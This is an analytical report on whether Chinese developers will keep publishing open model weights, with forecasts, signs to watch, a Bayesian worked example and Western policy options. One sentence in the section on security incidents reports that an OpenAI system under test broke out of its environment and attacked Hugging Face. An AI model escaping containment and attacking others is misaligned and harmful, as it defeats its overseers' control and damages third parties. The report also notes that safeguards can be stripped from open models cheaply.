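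Most forecasts that the Chinese state will order developers to stop releasing weights are conditional. Mark Witzke, a researcher on US–China technology policy, told Shen (2026) of the *South China Morning Post* that China might come to see its models as too dangerous to release, "especially in open form", as Washington saw Anthropic's Mythos. Trivium China, in *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026), noted that the US government was already working with developers to control who could use such models, and thought Beijing wanted a similar power. Schaefer added that officials might also persuade themselves to keep weights in the country for less rational reasons, just as they had delayed purchases of Nvidia chips while their own AI companies were begging for them.

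Prediction markets have covered only questions related to this one. In early 2026, traders on Manifold, where people bet play money, put the chance of China nationalising AI research at 9%. Nationalisation is much more drastic than an export ban, so the figure is at best a lower bound on the chance that the state will stop developers releasing weights. Other forecasts concern how soon Chinese models will catch up. Sentinel, a group that forecasts global risks, gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would reach the level of Claude Fable by March 2027.

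### How the earlier forecasts turned out

Published AI forecasts are right about half the time, even when well-informed people make them. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) grades 69 of the report's predictions since 2018, counting 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. One hit was a 2025 prediction that a Chinese laboratory would overtake American ones on a major leaderboard. It came true in July, when Kimi K3 overtook American models on Arena's WebDev leaderboard, which ranks models on building websites.

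The grades in this table are judgements, and some of the forecasts still have time to come true.

| Forecast | Made | What had happened by early December 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing will force developers to close (observers cited by Webster) | From January 2025 | MOFCOM proposed controls but has blocked no open release that is publicly known | Wrong so far |
| Leading developers are closing their best models (ChinaTalk) | April 2026 | Alibaba closed three of four; the other start-ups kept publishing | Mostly wrong |
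| Open systems will go on dominating (Taipei Times) | April 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu all published flagships | Right so far |
| Funding trouble, perhaps by the end of 2026 (Interconnects) | Spring 2026 | Moonshot raised billions; MiniMax's shares fell by more than 90% from their peak | Mostly wrong so far |
| Developers will charge hosts (Goldman Sachs, in Dina) | July 2026 | Moonshot and Alibaba require agreements from large hosts | Right |
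| Weights will wait for a security review, and MOFCOM will be slow (Trivium China Podcast) | July 2026 | Zhipu and MiniMax delay weights for their own reviews; MOFCOM has caused no visible delay | Half right |

Goldman Sachs deserves only modest credit for its forecast, because Dina's report appeared on 28 July, the day after Moonshot published K3 under a licence that required large hosts to pay.

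ChinaTalk's forecast was specific and well reasoned. After it appeared, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and Alibaba together published the weights of at least nine flagships by early December. The only flagships they had clearly decided to keep closed were three of Alibaba's Max models. Zhipu had yet to release the weights of GLM-5.4, and MiniMax those of M4. ChinaTalk had expected open releases to continue mainly among models a little behind the best Chinese ones, but in July the best Chinese model, Kimi K3, was open.

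Part of the mistake was treating a few product launches as a change of policy. Alibaba already had a closed tier, and Zhipu kept publishing its main GLM models even after launching GLM-5-Turbo. Only Qwen3.5-Omni was a clear retreat, since Alibaba had released the previous Omni model openly, as Hwang reported at the time. ChinaTalk had better evidence from Baidu, which released Ernie 4.5 openly in 2025 but sold Ernie 5.0 only as a closed model.

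ChinaTalk also assumed that the shortage of money, which was supposed to end open releases, would persist. By October, Moonshot had raised billions of dollars and DeepSeek was seeking billions more. Their open models had made both companies famous, so publishing weights helped to relieve the shortage. The article itself hinted at this objection when it remarked that it is easier to create a stir with an open model than with a closed one nobody wants to buy.

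Forecasters also tended to overlook ways developers could earn more while still releasing weights. A reader who returned to the article after the release of Kimi K2.6 pointed out in the ChinaTalk comments that Moonshot had published the weights and raised its API prices by 58% in the same week. The reader concluded that the forecast had been "right about the incentives" and wrong about the outcome. Another reader had expected a long, slow move towards a mixture of open and closed models, which so far describes events better than either extreme.

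Forecasters who expected the state to end open releases were wrong for a similar reason. They assumed that worried officials would forbid open models, but MOFCOM drafted a rule that covers the strongest models and gives open releases an easy route to approval. Schaefer correctly named the technology export catalogue as one of two tools the ministry might use. She also said she could "almost guarantee" slow approvals, which has so far been wrong. Her reasons were sound, since rare earth licences had run late even when everyone involved wanted them, and data transfers abroad had been held up for two and a half years. But the automatic licence has not yet replaced temporary registration, so her prediction hasn't had a proper test.

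### Why the record may not hold at parity

Forecasters have underestimated how capable Chinese models would become, as well as how open their developers would be. According to Interconnects, Lambert did not expect in the spring that an open-weight equivalent of Mythos would appear in 2026, because the Chinese laboratories he had spoken to were so short of resources. Sentinel's forecasters expected one around 15 December, with a 90% range from May 2026 to May 2028. By the end of August anyone could download GLM-5.3, which exploited software flaws almost as often as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's test. GLM-5.3 was weaker overall, so Lambert may still be right if an equivalent must match Mythos across the board, but the most worrying ability, exploiting software flaws, arrived months before Sentinel's date. Chinese models could also reach parity before developers and officials have decided how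 to respond.

A developer might publish the weights of every flagship model, or it might publish them only until it has the best model in the world. Both policies produce the same releases until the developer takes the lead, so open flagships from a company in second place are not evidence for one policy over the other, no matter how many it releases.

Only decisions about models at or near the frontier can tell the two rules apart, and there have been few. Moonshot published K3 in the month it led the WebDev board, which is slight evidence for continued release. Alibaba withheld Qwen4-Max when its own charts showed the model narrowly ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 in software engineering. That counts a little against continued release, though neither company had the best model overall.

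The official position is also untested. The Strategist points out that Xi's phrase "open source and openness" is broad enough to cover chip designs, data sets and research, so officials could keep using it even if developers stopped releasing the weights of their best models. The chair's statement from the July conference included a request that governments respect companies' own choices about intellectual property. Tang Jie, the co-founder of Zhipu, wrote in *People's Daily* in May 2025 that the industry should treat open and closed models as "two legs", one serving the wider ecosystem and the other national security. A country could follow that advice by publishing everything except its best model.

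### Seven signs

A sign is useful if it is much more likely under one outcome than under the others. Another promise to support open source, for example, would be almost useless, because companies and officials would make one in every case except outright closure.

| Sign | State in early December 2026 | Change that would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Release lag | None at DeepSeek, 12 days at Moonshot, two weeks for GLM-5.3; GLM-5.4 and M4 pending | A start-up's flagship still unpublished three months after launch |
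| Licence terms | MIT at DeepSeek; Moonshot and Alibaba charge large hosts; MiniMax barred commercial use of M3 | DeepSeek drops MIT, or Moonshot makes people sign before they can download |
| Flagship included | Yes at DeepSeek and Moonshot; no at Alibaba | Moonshot keeps its next newly trained model closed, or Alibaba opens Qwen4-Max |
| Export licences | Draft offers automatic licences; no publicly known refusal | MOFCOM refuses or stalls an open release, or the final catalogue drops the automatic licence |
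| First L3 decision at DeepSeek | None announced; V4.1-Pro not yet launched | DeepSeek publishes an L3 model, or withholds one and keeps it closed after rivals overtake it |
| Company results | Zhipu and MiniMax lose more than they earn; Moonshot unlisted | Accounts show host fees paying for much of a developer's training, or sales falling after weights come out |
| Security incident | No serious attack publicly traced to a Chinese open model | A government attributes a damaging attack to one |

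The delay between a model's launch and the release of its weights will probably provide the first evidence. Zhipu opened GLM-5.4 to subscribers on 23 November and MiniMax announced M4 on 3 December, so the three-month limits for releasing their weights fall on 23 February and 3 March 2027. The limit is three months because a flagship lasts about that long before its developer replaces it. Zhipu released GLM-5.3's weights after two weeks. It would have to release GLM-5.4's by 7 December to match that, and waiting until January would more than double the delay. In July, Gradient Flow expected the first real signal to come from how laboratories ship their next models rather than from a dramatic ban.

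A longer lag in releasing weights may matter less to users than it does today. Schaefer suggested that within a year and a half many companies might pick a model that is good enough for their documents and keep it for years. A six-month wait for new weights would hardly affect those companies, though researchers and security teams would still notice because they need the newest models.

Growing sales would be an ambiguous sign. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals* (2026) reports one investor's view that open models are drawing customers, and perhaps future revenue, away from closed American ones. That success would give a developer a reason to keep releasing weights, but it would also reduce its need for the publicity they bring. Interpreting the growth would require accounts that break down the developer's revenue by source. Fees from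 companies that host its models would be the clearest evidence that it can afford to keep releasing weights.

Security incidents can also push opinion either way. In July an OpenAI system under test broke out of its environment and attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed American models, but their guardrails misclassified the defenders as attackers, so it used Zhipu's open GLM-5.2. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* presents the episode as a case for open weights. Then a wave of serious software flaws came to light in what became known as "Black October". By the end of that month, Lambert had asked in a headline whether he had been wrong about open models and cyber risks (Interconnects post list, 2026). A disclosed flaw is different from an attack, and the list does not attribute any of the flaws to a Chinese model.

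An attack that investigators traced to a Chinese model would be the most sudden of the seven signs. Schaefer thought it could panic both governments into requiring approval for every release. The podcast's host added that foreigners would assume the Communist Party had done it on purpose, and Schaefer agreed.

### Revising a probability

A reader can use Bayes' rule to work out how far a sign should change an opinion. The reader writes down how likely each outcome seemed beforehand, multiplies it by the chance of seeing the sign if that outcome is on its way, and divides by the total:

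new probability = (old probability × chance of the sign under that outcome) ÷ (sum of these products for all outcomes)

Suppose we want to forecast which outcome will best describe China's most open near-frontier developer at the end of 2027, and that in spring 2027 MOFCOM delays the release of one flagship model's weights by more than three months. The numbers in the first two columns are assumptions, chosen to show the method.

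| Outcome | Assumed probability before | Assumed chance of such a delay | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued release | 25% | 2% | 0.5% | 4% |
| Growing lag or stricter licence | 50% | 10% | 5% | 41% |
| Commercial closure | 15% | 5% | 0.75% | 6% |
| State closure | 10% | 60% | 6% | 49% |
| Total | 100% | | 12.25% | 100% |

A sign that looks like the start of a ban raises the probability of state closure from 10% to 49% (6 / 12.25 = 0.49), so even then state closure is only about as likely as not.

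The result depends heavily on how likely a delay would be without state closure. If MOFCOM is as slow with weights as it was with rare earths, a three-month wait might be quite normal even if releases were merely coming later. Raising the chance of such a wait in that case from 10% to 30% puts the probability of state closure at 27% and makes a growing lag the most likely outcome, at 67%. An outright refusal would be stronger evidence of state closure than a delay, because slow paperwork couldn't explain it.

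A spring without such a delay would also be evidence. On the original assumptions, it would lower the probability of state closure from 10% to about 5%. People tend to forget to count the absence of a sign as evidence, which may be why some observers kept predicting an imminent ban even as open releases continued.

Signs with a common cause shouldn't count as separate evidence. If a cyberattack leads MOFCOM to stall three releases in the same week, the three delays are little more evidence of a ban than one would be. A reader who treated them as independent would end up almost certain of a ban because of a single decision.

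### Which outcome suits which developer

| Developer | Likeliest outcome | Main reason | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Continued release, except perhaps at L3 | Liang's views and control of the company | Pressure from investors, or a model that matches the frontier |
| Moonshot | Prompt release under a stricter licence | Needs foreign hosts and can now charge them | A clear lead, or US sanctions that cut off host fees |
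| Zhipu | Growing lag | Strong hacking abilities and launches in stages | A rival that publishes first |
| MiniMax | Stricter licence, with some lag | A low share price makes new capital expensive | M4 succeeding under looser terms |
| Alibaba | Commercial closure of the flagship | Sells through its own cloud | Falling clearly behind open rivals, as in August |
| ByteDance | Continued commercial closure | Has a mass audience already | Little in sight |
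| Meituan and Xiaomi | Continued release | Earn their money elsewhere and gain attention | A model worth selling |

Tencent is harder to classify. According to Hugging Face, it began releasing more of its own models in May 2025, mainly for images, video and 3D. ChinaTalk reported in April that Tencent still sold its flagship language models only through its cloud, but the company previewed an open Hunyuan 3 soon afterwards. Tencent has a cloud business and WeChat's audience, so it needs open weights about as little as ByteDance does.

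State closure is not the most likely outcome for any developer, but an order would affect some sooner than others. Kimi K3.1 Pro and M4 both exceed the draft's size threshold, and Zhipu's models are the most obvious target if officials worry about hacking.

If Chinese developers stopped releasing weights for commercial reasons, they would have to do so one company at a time. If five developers each had an even chance of stopping, independently of the others, all five would stop in only 1 of 32 cases. Their decisions are not independent, since a slump in investment would hit several at once, but each company that stopped would also leave more customers for those that stayed open. A state order, by contrast, could stop all five on the same day. For someone who needs only one strong open model, the final text of MOFCOM's catalogue therefore matters more than Alibaba's next decision.

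## Western policy if releases continue and if they stop

Western governments decide who may use Chinese weights in their own countries, and their chip controls and sanctions affect how good the next Chinese models are, but they have no say in MOFCOM's catalogue or Alibaba's next launch. By early December 2026, the United States had kept Chinese models out of parts of its government and made it harder for Chinese developers to get computing power, but American companies could still download and run the models.

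### Limits on government use

Congress first restricted the armed forces. Section 1532 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 prohibits the Pentagon from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek, High-Flyer, or China, Russia, Iran and North Korea generally, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) notes that contractors may not use these systems either, though the defence secretary can grant waivers for purposes such as research. Another section requires the intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems, according to Legis1. The Department of Homeland Security's October order added limits on DeepSeek in civilian procurement.

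Bills before Congress would go further. The No Adversarial AI Act would require any federal agency to get approval from Congress and the White House budget office before using AI from companies like DeepSeek, according to MeriTalk. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October 2026, would ban federal use of Chinese models and of software built on them. The Senate's defence bill for 2027 names ten developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and Alibaba. It also covers "derivative models", which take much of their weights or training material from a restricted model. These provisions were still proposals in mid-October, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*.

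The rule on derivative models would affect even companies that never deal with a Chinese firm. Cursor, for example, used a Kimi model to help build its Composer 2 coding agent, so the Pentagon might be unable to buy Composer 2 even if it ran only on American servers. A company with both government and private customers would have to maintain two versions of its product or drop the Chinese model, so procurement rules can reduce commercial use of Chinese models without banning it.

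### Proposals to ban or label Chinese models

In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to its Entity List, which would have required Americans to get a licence to export to them. It also drafted supply-chain rules against Chinese open models, and the White House considered letting companies host such models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who wanted to protect innovation from regulation stopped all these plans, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). In June 2026 an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the list, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026).

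Kimi K3 revived the debate in July. Cheung and Wang report that Washington was by then discussing country-of-origin bans and labels for models. But the White House's framework for testing advanced models, finished around the start of August, says that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the administration was still deciding separately what to do about Chinese models.

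Adding DeepSeek or Moonshot to the Entity List might affect American users less than supporters expect. Zhipu is already on the list, yet Amazon began offering Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in October and agreed to share the revenue. Commerce has a more direct power over technology supply chains. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* says Commerce could use it to bar American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending requests to Chinese APIs. Commerce has used this power against a single company, banning the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky in 2024, and against a whole category, restricting Chinese technology in connected cars in 2025.

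Labeling would be a milder step. A hospital could learn from a label that its scheduling software contains a Qwen model, but not whether the model is safe. Just Security therefore considers labels meaningless without public test results. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would provide some of this information by requiring the Commerce Department to publish assessments of leading Chinese models and compare them with American ones. The bill passed a House subcommittee on 1 September, according to its sponsor, Rep. Gabe Evans (2026).

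### Distillation and the threat of sanctions

*Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (O'Brien 2026) reports that in April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science adviser, accused foreign companies, mainly Chinese ones, of exploiting American models. According to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan 2026), three American security agencies said in September that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu had distilled American models on an industrial scale since late 2024. Just Security reports that Kratsios said Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions over such conduct.

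A House committee approved a bill against model theft by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The bill's text, published by the U.S. Congress, distinguishes "model extraction attacks" from distillation as a legitimate research method. The distinction is hard to apply. In the Associated Press's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution compared finding unauthorised distillation among ordinary requests to looking for needles in a haystack.

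MOFCOM called the September accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. It promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Zhou reports that, as of mid-October, the United States had not added any company to the Entity List over distillation.

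Developers can use distillation to build a model whether or not they release its weights. Alibaba, one of the six named companies, keeps its current flagship closed. Sanctions over distillation would therefore not reliably reduce the number of open models, and could punish a company that releases its weights while sparing one that doesn't.

American companies' own defences may matter more than sanctions. According to Zhou, Anthropic said in October that its new measures had cut by 90 to 99% the reasoning text that distillers could extract from its models. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that such safeguards have helped delay GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters that Zhipu had planned to release in November.

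### American controls on weights and chips

The United States has no general rule on exporting model weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of advanced closed models anywhere in the world. Cheung and Wang note that it exempted published weights and that the Trump administration withdrew it two days before it was due to take effect. The rule would not have kept Chinese weights out of the United States, because it controlled exports.

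The US government showed in June 2026 that it could still restrict an individual model. On 12 June, it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to switch the models off for everyone to comply. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way around the safeguards, but disagreed that a narrow weakness justified withdrawing a model. The government lifted the controls 18 days later (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026), after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

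A Commerce rule that took effect on 19 November also tightened chip controls by requiring licences that limit Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power in foreign data centres. It covers data centres in countries under American arms embargoes and in five others, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Before the rule, Chinese developers could rent Nvidia chips abroad without importing them. In July, senators had planned to add three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Sen. Banks, 2026).

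### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates models according to their risk and licence, whatever country they come from. Developers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare the technical documentation required of others, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", whose developers must test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

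Large Chinese flagships probably exceed that threshold. By a rough estimate, training Qwen3.8-Max took twice as many operations. The licence for Kimi K3 might also disqualify it from the exemption, because large hosts need Moonshot's permission. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from the market, but it can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

### If flagships stay open

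If releases continue, Western companies would keep getting a new near-frontier model every few months for the cost of running it. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's owner, Anysphere, have used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. Researchers could keep studying and altering the models' internals. Government testers could keep running private benchmarks on their own servers, so the West would know more about Chinese capabilities than if releases stopped.

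The risk of misuse would also be highest. In a joint report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's latest open model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The committees also cite public reports that an attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool, powered by a DeepSeek model, in a series of break-ins at large South Korean banks in late September and early October.

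The South Korean case is the closest so far to the kind of attack that might turn governments against open weights, though press reports are weaker evidence than an official investigation. Its significance also depends on how the attacker ran the model. If the attacker used DeepSeek's API, the company could have closed the account, and withholding the weights would not have prevented the attack. If the attacker ran a downloaded copy, nobody could have cut off access.

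Chip controls would slow both the spread of dangerous abilities and the supply of useful free models. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign computing power. Security teams would then have more time to fix software flaws before attackers got a better open model, but start-ups building on Moonshot's Kimi models would wait longer for improvements.

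### If flagships come late or with restrictions

Suppose Chinese developers match an American model four months after its launch, then hold the weights back for six more. The public could download a model that capable ten months after the launch instead of four. Security teams would have more time to prepare, though Chinese companies and their government could use the model during those six months. A restricted licence would not provide the same protection, because criminals can ignore a ban on commercial use.

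The effect on Western companies would depend on how they use the model. A new licence for hosts might not affect a bank that runs the model internally, but a cloud company would have to pay or stop selling it. Researchers could still use restricted models for many kinds of study, but a six-month delay in releasing weights would hinder work on the newest methods. Testers would have to rely on APIs until the weights came out, and could then check their results.

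Delays in releasing weights would also make the effects of chip controls harder to judge. If the best downloadable Chinese model were ten months behind the frontier, its developer's best internal model might be only four months behind. An official who looked only at published weights would overestimate how much the controls had slowed China. Officials would need to measure the gap separately for models the public can download and models Chinese developers can use themselves.

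### If flagships close

If releases stopped, existing copies would keep working, but they would soon fall behind, as MiniMax's M3 did when M4 came out six months later. Companies that want to run a model themselves would have to keep using an ageing Chinese one or switch to a Western model such as Meta's Muse Spark Open. Others could use an American or Chinese API. Researchers would lose access to the internals of the strongest Chinese models.

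If Chinese developers stopped releasing weights, new hacking abilities would spread more slowly to people who can't get them otherwise. GLM-5.3 would remain available, and Western open models could still add to the risk. The Chinese state would keep access to the strongest models. The West would therefore be safer from ordinary criminals but no safer from Chinese government hackers, and it would know less about what those hackers could do.

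The effects on outsiders would also depend on who closed the models. A company that closed its flagship model to earn more would probably still sell access abroad, so foreigners could test it through an API. A state order might keep the model inside China, and then foreigners couldn't test it even through an API.

If Chinese developers stopped releasing the weights of their latest models, the argument that chip controls deprive Western users of good free models would be much weaker. Supporters of the controls would have a simpler case, because any slowdown would mainly affect Chinese developers and their customers. But it would be harder to tell whether the controls were working, and therefore harder to justify their cost to American chipmakers with evidence.

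### Policies for an uncertain future

| Policy | Flagships stay open | Flagships come late or restricted | Flagships close |
|---|---|---|---|
| More testing capacity | Test the weights within days | Test the API, then check the weights | Write new private tests for each API |
| Archived copies | Repeat old tests exactly | Compare API results with a known model | Keep older models available for users and research |
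| Better cyber defence | Protect against each new release | Use the extra time to fix flaws | Protect against old copies and government hackers |
| Western open models | Give users more choice | Offer an alternative to fees and delays | Replace the missing Chinese models |
| Ban on hosting Chinese models | Reduces dependence on new releases | Also cuts off licence fees | Affects only older models |
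| Oversight of hosting contracts | Little use under the MIT licence | Shows what hosts have agreed to | Little use |
| Negotiated access for foreign testers | Unnecessary | Useful before the weights come out | Possibly the only way to test |

The first four policies are useful whatever Chinese developers decide. Testing is also cheap. Just Security estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a robust programme at CAISI, including regular tests of Chinese models. The results must also be published promptly. According to Just Security, CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the Commerce Department held the findings for months.

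An archive would be cheaper still, since even Kimi K3.1 Pro fits on an ordinary hard disk. Besides the weights, the archive should keep the licence, the software needed to run the model, and a checksum (a short number calculated from the file that shows whether anyone has altered it). A laboratory could then repeat a test on the same model years later. Without an archive, the original file could be hard to identify among thousands of altered copies.

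Western open models need more money and carry some of the same risks as Chinese ones. The House committees found that the United States lacks an open model that competes with the Chinese ones on price and performance. The American start-up Reflection AI released a recent attempt, Beam, in October. Zhou reports that Beam has 501 billion parameters, less than a fifth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that Nvidia has invested about $800 million in the company. Public funding for such models would be most valuable if Chinese releases stopped, but it would have to start before then because a developer needs time to build a team and train a model.

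The last three policies in the table depend much more than the others on whether releases continue. For example, offering Beijing concessions for access to a model would make little sense if anyone could download it. A government could draft these policies now and wait to use them until the evidence favored one outcome.

### The argument over restrictions

Supporters of restrictions fear that American companies will come to depend on Chinese models. The House committees compare the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers kept buying after a warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove the equipment.

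Unlike Huawei's equipment, a downloaded model doesn't need its maker's servers or updates. An American company can also put another model behind the same software, sometimes with little work. The committees reply that a replacement can take months and that companies often don't know which products contain a Chinese model. This is a good reason to keep a record of the models in use, especially in banks and power companies, but a weaker reason to ban Chinese models everywhere, because a company that knows what it runs and has tested a substitute can switch if it needs to.

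Supporters also argue that a model can be unsafe even on an American server. Just Security cites research by the security company CrowdStrike, which found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a prompt touched on topics the Communist Party considers sensitive. If 20% of answers normally had such flaws, up to 30% would have them when the prompt touched on those topics. Chinese models also repeat the Party's positions on history and territory. Local hosting prevents the developer from collecting a user's data, but it doesn't correct these faults.

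Opponents answer that users can inspect a published model and retrain it, which they can't do with a closed one. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, also says the leading closed laboratories want the government to eliminate their open competitors. A source close to the administration told Axios that the laboratories or their allies propose a ban on open models every three to five months. The laboratories' commercial interest is a reason to check their claims carefully, but it doesn't show that the claims are false.

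Neither side has a good way to prevent criminal misuse. Just Security, which favours restrictions, concedes that a ban cannot recall weights people have already downloaded. Banning American companies from hosting the models would hardly hinder an attacker who has a copy and rents chips in another country. It would mostly affect law-abiding companies, including security firms that use open models to look for flaws.

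The case for restrictions is therefore strongest where a faulty or manipulated answer could do the most harm, such as in defence, government networks and critical infrastructure. Public tests would help ordinary businesses more than a ban based on a model's origin, and would give officials evidence for a narrower ban if one model turned out to be unusually dangerous.

### How Western policy could change Chinese decisions

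Chinese developers publish weights partly to reach American customers who distrust Chinese APIs, and an American ban could remove that reason. Moonshot would also lose licence fees from American hosts. DeepSeek has less to lose, because its MIT licence earns it no fees.

An American ban on Chinese models would probably not be enough by itself to stop Chinese developers from releasing weights, because they would still have customers in other countries. Beijing's reaction could matter more. MOFCOM has threatened countermeasures, and Beijing would lose less influence by keeping weights from going abroad if Americans could no longer use them anyway. A ban intended to reduce dependence could then also leave American testers without access to new models.

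Chip policy could push developers in either direction. Looser limits on chip sales would ease the shortage and bring Chinese models closer to the frontier, which would weaken two reasons for openness. Tighter limits would preserve those reasons. But if they led Moonshot to release a major model only once a year, each model would have to earn money for longer, and Moonshot might want more than 11 days as the only seller before releasing the weights.

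Defences against distillation have a similar effect without closing the American market. If they slow Chinese developers, those developers will have less of an advantage to protect and may keep releasing weights. If the defences fail and a Chinese company takes the lead, it may stop releasing weights to protect its own model from distillation.

American restrictions on closed models can also increase demand for Chinese open ones. The June suspension showed foreign companies that they could lose an American model in a single evening. A company running Kimi or Qwen on its own servers would not have lost access. One expert expected the suspension order to "reverberate" across the Asia-Pacific region, according to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Each such suspension makes open weights more useful to foreign customers, which gives Chinese developers more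 reason to release them.

Western policy therefore has some influence, mainly over companies that want Western customers, such as Moonshot and Zhipu. It has little influence over Alibaba, which can sell through its own cloud, and even less over ByteDance. American officials could more reliably affect how far Chinese models lag behind than whether Chinese developers release their weights.

### Allies and developing countries

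American restrictions could also affect countries that have built on Chinese models. Singapore's national AI programme based a recent model on Alibaba's Qwen, and Cheung and Wang report quick uptake of Chinese models in Africa and Latin America. Under the Senate's proposed rule on derivative models, the Pentagon could not use Singapore's model, even though a friendly government paid for it. Firms in allied countries might have to choose between a cheap Chinese base model and American government customers.

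If Chinese developers stopped releasing the weights of their flagship models, these countries could keep using the models they already have but would need a new source of improvements. A rich country could pay for an American API or help fund an open alternative. A poorer one might have to keep using an old model or accept whatever terms China offered. Beijing could share new weights privately with members of its World AI Cooperation Organization, which would preserve its influence in those countries while keeping the weights from Western companies and testers.

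The November chip rule has already affected some of these countries. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres are looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. A government whose data centres lose business because of American policy may be less willing to join a ban on Chinese models, especially if Washington offers no affordable alternative.

Joint testing would require less of allies than a common ban. The United States and nine other governments, including Britain's, already share evaluation methods through an international network. Just Security proposes that close partners turn this into regular joint assessments and also work with testing bodies in countries such as India and Poland. Each country could then use the same evidence but decide for itself what to allow. An African ministry with no testing laboratory could read the published results before building a public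 service on Qwen. If the results were bad, the ministry would still need another model it could afford to run.
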